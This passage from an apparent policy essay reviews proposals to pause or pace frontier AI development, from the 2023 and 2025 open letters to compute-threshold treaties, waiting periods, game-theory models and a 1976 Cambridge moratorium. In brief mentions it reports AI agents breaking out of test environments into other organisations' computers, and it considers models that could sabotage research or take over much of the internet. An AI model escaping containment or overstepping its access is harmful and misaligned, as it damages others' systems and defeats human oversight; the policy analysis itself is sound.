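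In 2025 the signatories set the threshold at superintelligence, which nobody had built. This key term in their thirty-word demand has two definitions. The preamble, quoted in BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*, describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. Hardin's press release lowers this to "most". A model that beats everyone at mathematics, programming and translation but cannot manage a household's affairs might meet only the second definition.

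The two conditions for lifting the prohibition are also vague. A "broad" consensus need not be unanimous, but the signatories named no body to judge whether one exists, and leading AI researchers have disagreed about safety for years. They also left "strong public buy-in" undefined. A poll, a referendum and a citizens' assembly would each measure something different, and buy-in in one country might not satisfy people in another. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's director, complained that AI developers had never asked humanity whether it approved, and presented the institute's own poll as the answer. But a poll of first reactions seems an inadequate basis for lifting the prohibition.

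Stuart Russell called the statement a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that might cause human extinction. On this reading, the important change is that developers would have to show that the technology is safe, whereas normally critics have to show that a technology is dangerous before anyone stops it.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 letter, says that the world's leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. It says industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". It does not call for a slowdown now, though it is easy to misreport that way. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

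Some went further than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that, to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, identified three claims implicit in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that building the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. They were uncertain how things would turn out but still supported preparing, as long as governments chose measures that would do little harm if the danger proved smaller than people feared.

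### Who signed, and what they meant by it

Fortune (2023) reported that the 2023 letter had more than 1,100 signatures when it appeared. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who made neural networks practical, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Elon Musk. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, within months.

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, contacted the first hundred signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause to ask why they had signed. Relatively few of those who answered feared that AI was about to threaten humanity's existence, although much of the public had understood the letter that way. Many were worried about the race between companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Many also doubted that a pause would happen or achieve much, and signed to draw attention to the problem. The people who answered may not be typical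 even of the first hundred, let alone of the thirty thousand who signed later. But the interviews are good evidence that people can sign a letter without agreeing with everything in it.

The 2025 signatories were a more surprising group. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed alongside the right-wing commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, five Nobel laureates and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. They would probably not have agreed on the detailed programme of regulators, audits and liability rules in the 2023 letter. In 2025 they had to agree on only thirty words, which left out such details.

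Most heads of AI companies did not sign. Futurism's *Steves Unite* reported that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were absent. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic did sign.

Nine months later, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and several of Anthropic's founders. That is a remarkable change, but the request was also much easier to accept because it didn't ask the signers' employers to stop anything. The official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts even posted messages in support. An engineer who signed risked far less than a junior programmer in the 1950s who considered refusing military work.

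### The replies of 2023

The 2023 letter drew objections from people who were also worried about AI. In early April, nineteen current and former leaders of the AAAI published their own letter, listing concerns about errors, biased recommendations, privacy, jobs and new tools for criminals. Eric Horvitz, who had convened the association's 2008–09 panel, was one of them. The group wanted researchers, companies, governments and civil society to work together on using AI responsibly, and more research to understand the systems better, but did not ask for a pause. Their advice was close to the panel's, though less reassuring.

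In July 2023, after further warnings about human extinction, the British Computer Society organised a more pointed reply, a letter signed by more than 1,300 people that called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. The Society wanted Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards, so that the people who build and manage AI would be qualified and follow an ethical code. Such standards suit a hospital that buys a diagnostic program, since somebody can be responsible for testing it properly. They are less help with the concern of those who signed the 2023 call for a pause, who feared that even the creators of the largest models could not understand or reliably control them, because a code can only require engineers to use methods that are already known.

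A third reply came from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is the first reference in the letter's notes. The paper is about the costs of very large language models, which it describes as stitching together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. The four were unhappy that the letter cited it in support of a warning about "human-competitive intelligence" and "powerful digital minds". They answered that the harms were already happening and came from the decisions of people and companies. They pointed to exploited workers, data taken without permission, the mass of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that made companies document their training data and held them accountable for what their systems did.

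The letter's critics had a good point that pausing the training of larger models would not have helped a worker already being harmed by an existing model, since that model would have stayed on the market. The two sides disagreed less about remedies than their tone suggests. The letter also called for liability, auditing and ways to mark synthetic content, and its critics supported some of these measures, including the marking. They objected most to the framing of the proposals, which focused on the machine and let companies present themselves as its worried guardians.

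Amodei (2026) raised another objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalling that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what developers would do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He thought studying them to learn how to control dangerous models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

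This is a stronger version of the argument made by the AI researchers at Villa Serbelloni that it was too early to act, because it includes a test for when to act, which is whether researchers can learn something from studying the models. It is a fairly good objection to the half of the 2023 proposal that concerned laboratories. It does not address the other half, since governments could have used the time to appoint auditors and learn to track large computing centres without having a deceptive model to study. Some of that work had still not been done when Amodei wrote.

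No laboratory adopted the pause. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concluded that the letter made headlines but did not affect the industry's pace.

### Turning a prohibition into rules

Enforcing the 2025 statement requires something inspectors can measure, because nobody can inspect a model for superintelligence before it exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, uses computing power as that measure. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, and presented their plan at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

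Their unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic on a chip. Adding up all the operations in a training run gives its size, and the plan treats three sizes differently:

- **More than 10²⁴ operations:** prohibited.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** allowed with approval and monitoring.
- **Less than 10²²:** free of restrictions.

The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the pause. Its members would find existing AI chips through company records, power use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would then check that chips in large data centres were running existing models and not training new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, widely used AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

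A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low:

training time = operations in the run ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

If each chip performs 500 trillion useful operations a second, sixteen chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so someone cheating with a permitted cluster would make little progress. A thousand hidden chips would take about three weeks. The sixteen-chip limit protects the lower threshold of 10²² much less well, because a permitted cluster could pass it in two weeks without anyone's approval.

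Limiting computing would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of it. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given model each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would produce a model as good as a run of 8 × 10²⁴ would today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They intend the restrictions to be narrow and compare them with existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research.

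This part of the plan comes closest to the relinquishment that Bill Joy proposed, though it is meant to be temporary. It is also the hardest part to define. A chemist can list the ingredients of nerve gas, but a more efficient training method might help a hospital as much as a laboratory trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would also find it harder to detect an idea about algorithms, which fits on a few sheets of paper, than to count chips in a warehouse.

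The plan would prohibit much more than many signatories of the 2025 statement may have had in mind. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so under the agreement people could keep using it but nobody could train a model like it. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the threshold low because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Their argument is reasonable if one shares their estimate of the danger. But the Future of Life Institute promised in its press release that the signatories were not slowing AI development and wanted better tools for medicine and energy, and some of those tools might need larger models.

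Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed halt would deprive the world of useful AI and end the United States' technological lead, that inspections could expose secrets, and that governments might abuse some of the new powers. They expect the halt could last decades and admit that the political will for it does not exist. They justify it by weighing these drawbacks against a chance of extinction that many experts put at around 10%, far above what regulators tolerate from a nuclear power station.

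The proposed agreement addresses the 2025 statement's first condition, safety, more clearly than its second, public buy-in. It would last until people could develop superintelligence safely. An executive council would govern it, with the United States and China as the first members, and it is hard to see how two governments could certify everyone else's buy-in.

### Four ways to slow one country's companies

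In August 2026, a week after *Pacing the Frontier* came out, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published options for a government that wanted to slow its own AI companies. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) described these options as tentative. They argued that the United States could require pacing immediately, without waiting for a treaty, although preparation would reduce its downsides and make it more effective.

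The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those that companies keep for themselves. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. Compliance is comparatively easy to check because no training is allowed. Lifland and colleagues regarded the pause as a stopgap.

A milder option is to regulate how companies divide their computing power. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including building better models. A company could label ordinary development as safety research, and auditors would struggle to tell the two apart. To discourage this, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so any company that used it to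 develop a better model would be giving the work to competitors. But a useful discovery would then spread to every competitor and every other country.

The government could instead restrict which models help with AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggested allowing only those that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. They also hoped this would delay when a model could sabotage the research or shape its successor to share its own goals.

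The final option is to set a limit on the risk itself and have independent assessors decide whether each company is below it. They thought this option was the best in principle, because companies could develop quickly where they had strong evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer methods even if those were less efficient. They also thought it was the easiest to undermine, because an incompetent or malicious government could distort such subjective judgments.

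Their illustrative limit was an existential risk below 1% a month. That sounds strict until one adds up the months. If a company used its full allowance throughout the year, the risk for the year would be

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

With three such companies and independent risks, the total risk would be about 30%. Scher and colleagues regard a total of 10% as unacceptable. The limit was only an example, and a regulator could choose a lower one, but nobody can measure such risks to within a percentage point. A limit of 0.01% a month would look much safer but be even harder to check.

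### Amodei's two essays

Amodei had signed the July letter, which made only a mild request. In September he went further, writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. He thought a group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

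Amodei proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training and that he would welcome more time for public deliberation, though he did not describe how this would work.

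Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that the company would act alone only in letting others monitor it. Slowing down still depended on its rivals, and on the US government exempting the companies from competition law so that they could discuss it. Evaluators matter because companies will not trust a shared limit unless somebody can check it, but being able to monitor a company does not give evaluators the power to slow it down.

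Altman agreed that the industry should control the pace of frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk replied that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

By the end of November, Anthropic had voluntarily slowed its own work a little. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, mostly to protect the model's files from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, staff who moved to security work during the delay helped find and fix more than 18,000 problems in the company's systems. Amodei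 also set out five elements for a US law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period after a model's training ends, before it may help build its successor. He suggested that Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for models that advance the frontier, with an exception for safety research. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from growing out of control.

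An invented example shows how it would work. Suppose that a company needs 180 days to build its next model, and that each new model halves the time needed for the one after it. The company builds five generations in 349 days, the last of them in 11. Adding a wait before each model can help with the next gives these totals:

| Waiting period | Time to build five generations |
|---|---|
| None | 349 days |
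| 14 days | 419 days |
| 60 days | 649 days |
| 90 days | 799 days |
| Nine months | 1,719 days |

A two-week wait makes little difference when building a model takes half a year. Once building takes 11 days, the same wait more than doubles the cycle, and a 90-day wait makes it nine times as long. The rule therefore has the most effect when progress is fastest, which is when people would most need time to study each model. A fixed six-month pause, by contrast, stops everything at once and then ends.

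The real effect would be smaller than in the table, because people and older models can keep working during the wait. How much smaller depends on how much of the speed comes from the newest model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Amodei thought current models could not build their successors alone but might be able to soon.

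Somebody also has to decide what counts as advancing the frontier and what counts as safety research. Techniques for making a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, and a company under pressure will prefer to count work on them as safety research. Lifland and colleagues' rule about publishing results would help. Evaluators inside the company might help too, provided they can see what the company is using each model for.

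In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that evaluators could see enough. He praised the commitment to evaluators but reported that companies were not giving them everything an employee would get, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worried that a company could meet a legal requirement for risk reports with a document written for that purpose and keep its real assessment elsewhere.

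Mowshowitz's more basic complaint concerned Amodei's statement that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons were that authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believed people could build it safely. A pause that everyone joined would remove only the first reason. Mowshowitz wanted him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant countries and companies, and to explain why he was confident about safety. Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to think AI could not be built safely. He did not say what evidence would change its mind, so outsiders cannot tell whether the promise now requires Anthropic to stop.

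His objection is in some tension with his own proposal that the US government be able to halt advanced AI development temporarily. The two positions are consistent if the halt is an emergency power and he objects to using it now.

### Do the leaders gain?

Many people suspected the motives behind the essays. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the first appeared, and had been on the stock market for less than two weeks when the second did. When a company warns that its product is dangerously powerful, it also tells investors that the product is powerful. Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers saw the September essay as a marketing ploy before the share sale, while others thought its proposal was far too weak. Around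 the time of the 2025 statement, the AI researcher Yann LeCun had called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning of dangers while building the systems himself.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, raised a more practical objection, reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argued that rules for frontier companies favour the firms that can afford many lawyers, because those firms help to write the rules and then keep competitors out. He added that Amodei said a great deal about making AI trustworthy but nothing about making the officials with a kill switch trustworthy. Le Pogam identified a real gap, since Scher and colleagues and Lifland and colleagues both list abuse by governments among the risks of their own plans.

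Whether a pause helps the leading companies depends on how it is designed. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B. If a law stops both at the same time, A keeps its lead without effort, and its investors no longer need to worry that B will catch up. If the law applies only to models that advance the frontier, A has to wait while B keeps improving, and the lead shrinks. The 2023 letter proposed the second kind of pause. Anyone with a model weaker than GPT-4 could have spent the six months catching up with OpenAI, so Musk could be suspected of signing to gain time to catch up, rather than to protect a lead.

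Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that reasoning, six weeks is a large part of a lead, so Anthropic's voluntary delay put it at a disadvantage, and Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. A legal waiting period for everyone at the frontier would remove that disadvantage. This gives Anthropic a commercial interest in the law, but it has that interest because it slowed down first.

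Other details count against the charge. Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed, and he did not want compliance to protect companies from being sued for harm. A firm that only wanted comfortable rules would probably have asked for the opposite. But a rich company can still afford audits and evaluators more easily, and a challenger would have to start paying for them on reaching the frontier, just when it became a threat to the leaders. A regulator could charge the largest companies for the evaluators' work and provide it free to new ones, which would meet much of Le Pogam's objection while keeping the rules.

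### Keeping models off the internet

In October 2026, between Amodei's two essays, a group of scientists asked in a letter for better containment of the most advanced AI, rather than slower development. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports that the letter had 463 signatories from 34 countries, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell. By then, several companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers.

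The signatories asked companies to start by "air gapping" any model capable of cyberattacks, which means keeping it on machines with no connection to outside networks. An international body would then set standards for safely giving such models more access. Companies would also have to report containment failures, which the body would record in a register that the public could eventually read. A month earlier, six large technology companies had signed an accord with the White House on voluntary safety measures. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the scientists did not think voluntary promises were enough.

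This proposal is the closest AI researchers have come to the biologists' decision at Asilomar in 1975 to let experiments resume behind physical barriers that matched the estimated risk. Research can continue, so nobody has to define superintelligence or agree on how long to stop. But an air gap is practical only during training and testing. An agent that customers pay to book travel or search the web has to be online, and its safety then depends on standards that the proposed body has yet to write.

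LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He had argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of a threat to humanity's existence. That would be a good reason not to sign the 2025 statement, whose preamble mentions extinction. His view is easier to reconcile with the October letter. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the signatories themselves blaming "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Engineers in other industries respond to careless failures by writing standards and reporting accidents. Someone who shares LeCun's view could support both for AI and still think that an international body, or an air gap for every capable model, went further than the problem required.

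## Whether a pause and a public discussion need each other

The scientists who wanted dangerous models kept off the internet did not ask companies to stop building them or ask anyone to consult the public. Most calls to halt AI work have also given the public little part in the process, and most public dialogues have gone on while companies kept building. A pause and a public discussion may each work poorly without the other, because people may finish discussing the work after companies have made the important choices, and a few experts or officials will decide when a pause ends if nobody outside the field joins in.

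### The case for pausing in order to discuss

The argument for combining the two has five premises:

1. The public should have the main say in how far a risky technology goes.
2. People need time to discuss it properly.
3. AI is advancing faster than they can discuss it.
4. Governments can make a pause hold.
5. People would spend the pause on discussion.

Most people don't understand the technology, which is an obvious objection to giving them the main say. Government leaders don't understand it either, as Park and Thacher (1977) replied in *Dealing With Experts*, an article on recombinant DNA for the magazine of Science for the People. Leaders decide by judging which experts are credible and what those experts stand to gain, and ordinary people can do the same. Elections already give the public some say, which is a harder objection to answer, but voters choose between parties on dozens of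 issues at once and can't approve one use of AI while refusing another. Where legislators have not acted, the companies decide by default.

A public discussion takes time, but most of it is spent on work around the sittings, since a citizens' jury usually sits for less than a week. A British citizens' council on biometrics (identifying people by their faces, voices or other bodily features) first met in February 2020 and reported in March 2021, with a long interruption for the pandemic. Organisers could avoid some of this delay by preparing before a technology arrives, but they would have to guess what to ask about.

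The technology keeps changing during a public discussion. The Chinese company Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A thirteen-month discussion that began when the first of these came out would have finished after the third.

Still, a new model takes time to change society. In the 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI to transform the economy over decades, because hospitals, courts and offices adopt new tools slowly. If so, people have years to discuss AI in hospitals even though the models change twice a year. This is a good objection for harms that come through adoption, but it fails for harms that a single laboratory can cause. When OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in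 July 2026, the harm did not depend on customers adopting them. The argument from speed therefore supports a pause on the most capable models much better than a pause on, say, AI tutors in schools.

### When two rival states would both stop

Many critics think a pause cannot hold, because each country does better by continuing to develop AI, whatever its rivals do. After the 2025 statement on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tested this reasoning with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

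Their model has two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard. Each can pause or race towards superintelligence. Racing makes a state more likely to win but gives it a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built. Roussel and colleagues based that figure on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. A state that wins and stays in control gets a payoff of 1. If its rival wins and stays in control, it gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a cost C, which can be far larger than 1. A state's expected payoff is then

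payoff = p × [s − (1 − s) × C] + (1 − p) × [r × (1 − W) − (1 − r) × C]

Here p is the state's chance of winning, s is the chance that it would stay in control if it won, and r is the same chance for its rival. The values of s and r are each 1 if the state they describe pauses and 0.85 if it races.

Suppose that the rival pauses. Pausing too is at least as good as racing when

C ≥ W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

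If the rival races, the condition for pausing is stricter:

C ≥ s × W ÷ (1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

In both conditions, s is 0.85, the value for racing, and q is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. B is the speed the state gains by racing, equal to (1 − s) ÷ σ, where σ is technological uncertainty. When σ is small, a slight lead almost guarantees victory.

Take two evenly matched states, so that q is 0.5, with W at 1 (the winner takes everything) and σ at 0.1. Then B is 1.5. A state should pause alongside a pausing rival if C is at least 1.59, and should pause even against a racing rival if C is at least 8.86. Now suppose that both governments think losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good, so C is 2. Each state's payoffs are:

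| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| State races | 0.45 | 0.13 |

A state that races against a paused rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%, but the 15% risk leaves it slightly worse off than if it had paused too. If the rival races, the state does better to race as well. A mutual pause and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each government expects of the other. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust". When C is below 1.59, both states race. When it is above 8.86, both pause even if they don't trust each other. If the states are unequal, the Frontrunner may pause while the Laggard races to overtake it.

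This shows that self-interest does not always favour racing. It also suggests that diplomacy could help. If the two governments agreed to share enough of the benefits to bring W down to 0.7, a mutual pause would be stable once C passed about 0.8.

It is much less clear that real governments are near these thresholds. Roussel and colleagues infer from expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes that the perceived cost of losing control, C, is rising. But nobody has measured C for any government, so it could rise and still be too low. Two of the seven researchers have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the moratorium they studied. The model also treats each country as one rational actor making one choice, whereas a president facing an election in two years may care more about next year's economy.

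A deeper problem is that the model assumes researchers will use a pause to make superintelligence perfectly safe. In the model, a state that pauses still has a chance of winning, and if it wins, it has no risk of losing control. If a pause only reduced that risk from 15% to 10%, it would be worth less, and a state would need a stronger reason to join.

### If only the United States slowed down

A pause might also begin in one country. Amodei argued that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead. His argument assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their present speed. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, disputes that assumption.

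Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to Epoch, a group that measures AI progress. American companies have about sixteen times as much computing power, which the Institute for Progress estimates should give them a lead of about thirteen months. The institute attributes most of the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves effort by staying close behind the leader. Chinese developers also copy proven methods and buy training data once its price has fallen, and spies steal secrets. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would benefit less from following them.

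ChinaTalk considered two ways of slowing AI development. Under the first, the government limits how much computing power companies may use for development, or how far they may use AI to do AI research. This would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, since each step up in ability takes several times more computing than the last. If sixteen times the computing, or four doublings, is worth thirteen months, then companies that gave up half of their computing would lose roughly three months. If a law instead cut the share of computing that a company uses to develop models from 60% to 5%, the 5% being an example from Lifland and colleagues, the company would lose nearly a year. That is more than the whole present lead, which would disappear unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

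The other way is to make companies wait longer before releasing finished models. If learning from American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies delay their releases by an extra six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might barely change. ChinaTalk acknowledges that this does not slow the growth of abilities inside the companies. The public would have time to discuss how people should use a new model, but only after it had been built.

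Recent events support the idea that Chinese developers depend on American ones. The Business Times reports that Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot, which rents much of its computing abroad, expected to need a year or more between major releases if new US rules cut off that supply entirely. These accounts come from unnamed sources, and Moonshot has denied that distillation explained the performance of its latest model. Blocking distillation is also somewhat at odds with delaying American releases, because if the blocking succeeds, Chinese developers will have less to lose from the delay.

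Even a correct estimate of the lead may not persuade anyone to slow down. People in Washington told Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could feel comfortable with pacing. When Qian asked how big, nobody had a clear answer. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian's paper, attributes this more to anxiety than to measurement. When people see that China is behind on tests of AI ability, they point to something else, such as its electricity supply. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into AI. The required lead is as undefined as the "significant degree" of development that the researchers at Villa Serbelloni were waiting for in 1972.

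In the game-theoretic model, a bigger lead could make an agreement harder. If the Frontrunner has a 73% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, it would join a mutual pause even if C were only 0.4. The Laggard, which will probably lose unless it takes a risk, would join only if C were at least 2.8. With C still at 2, the Laggard races, and the Frontrunner then does better to race too. Drafting might make a pause possible again. If a Laggard without a leader to follow gained only half as much speed by racing on, its threshold would fall to about 1.6, and both states would again prefer a mutual pause.

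A pause can therefore hold under some conditions, and a short slowdown by one country threatens its lead less than Amodei's limit implies. Neither analysis covers secret cheating by a government, which is why so many proposals for a longer halt begin with counting chips.

### Six months in Cambridge

People might also waste a pause. The 2023 letter, quoted at length in *Future Shock*, an article on the governance of generative AI, set out plenty of work for developers and policymakers during a pause but none for ordinary people. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors replied that the people most affected by AI should help make decisions about it, and that researchers with financial ties to the industry should not make them alone. A company could also use the pause to lobby against regulation or buy chips to use when it ended.

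One way to prevent this is to order the halt and the discussion together. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did so in July 1976, when Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which had resumed after the Asilomar conference. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Harvard had announced a public meeting in a newspaper's classified advertisements, which used the word "renovate" and did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people came. In June a local weekly put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed quarrelling with the university, then called public hearings. In a recording from MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, he tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning scientific abbreviations.

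At the second hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium and for a board to examine the research, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The moratorium covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratory containment, the two strictest of four levels, according to accounts from the time, though Scheffler writes that it covered all recombinant DNA work in the city. The council later extended it by three months.

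The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the board. Some people wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he thought the supporters and opponents would spend their time lobbying the neutral members. Others wanted scientists. He replied in his letter for the City of Cambridge (1976) that the question had arisen because scientists disagreed, and that it would be extremely hard to find knowledgeable ones who had not made up their minds. He appointed residents instead, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, and a nun who worked for a hospital board. They could hire consultants and ask the universities for reports.

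The members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Scientists from Harvard and MIT also campaigned during the halt, setting up street stalls and showing councillors around their laboratories.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under stricter rules than the federal ones. The council agreed, nine votes to none. Cambridge City Council's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required specially weakened bacteria for every P3 experiment and a community representative on each institution's safety committee. Laboratories had to try to find out whether the bacteria survived in their workers' intestines. Anyone who broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. The ordinance also banned the riskiest class of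 experiments.

Cambridge's halt on recombinant DNA research is the best case for combining a pause with public discussion. The members of the city's review board had no background in the field, but they understood the technical dispute well enough to change the rules. The Harvard Crimson quoted George Wald, who opposed the research, praising the board's "sober judgement", and reported that Matthew Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed. The halt gave Harvard and MIT a reason to cooperate, because they could not begin the work until the city decided. The city council was almost evenly split on whether to stop the research, but it later agreed unanimously on how the work should continue.

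But the case was unusually easy. The halt lasted six months and covered a few laboratories in one city, and Harvard had not yet built the laboratory in question. Sullivan had asked the board to consider only public health. Its members wrote that the ethics of genetic research deserved "the broadest possible dialogue" but lay outside their task. Park and Thacher complained that this left out who would profit from genetic engineering and what people would use it for. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on the early experiments, later said that the debate had focused on accidents and ignored deliberate misuse.

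During the halt, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA there is time to think* (1976) went much further, calling for a national debate on the ethics of genetic engineering while all the research moved for several years to one site, such as a former biological warfare laboratory. This would have dealt with the omissions, but a city council could not have ordered it, and scientists would have fought it much harder than they fought a six-month delay.

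### The case for discussing without stopping

Someone who wants public discussion but no pause can argue that people learn what a technology does by using it, that a pause moves the work elsewhere, and that gradual reform is the best way to deal with an uncertain future.

British police use of face recognition is good evidence that people can learn about a technology's problems by using it. South Wales Police began trials in public places in 2016. Ed Bridges, supported by the civil rights group Liberty, took the force to court, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal found its use of the technology unlawful, with "fundamental deficiencies" in the legal framework. People could have predicted some of these problems in a discussion before the trials, but the judges had real deployments to examine. In the meantime, however, the public served as test subjects. That may be acceptable when a court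 can stop the harm afterwards, but it is a poor way to learn about irreversible harm.

Evidence from Cambridge is mixed on whether halts move work elsewhere. Under the ordinance, Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT or outside the city until their own laboratory was ready. Scheffler also describes how Walter Gilbert, a Harvard scientist who helped found the company Biogen, took important gene-cloning experiments to Britain's biological warfare laboratories at Porton Down because he feared delay at home. David Baltimore, a virologist at MIT, told the university's provost, "We need to be cloning now."

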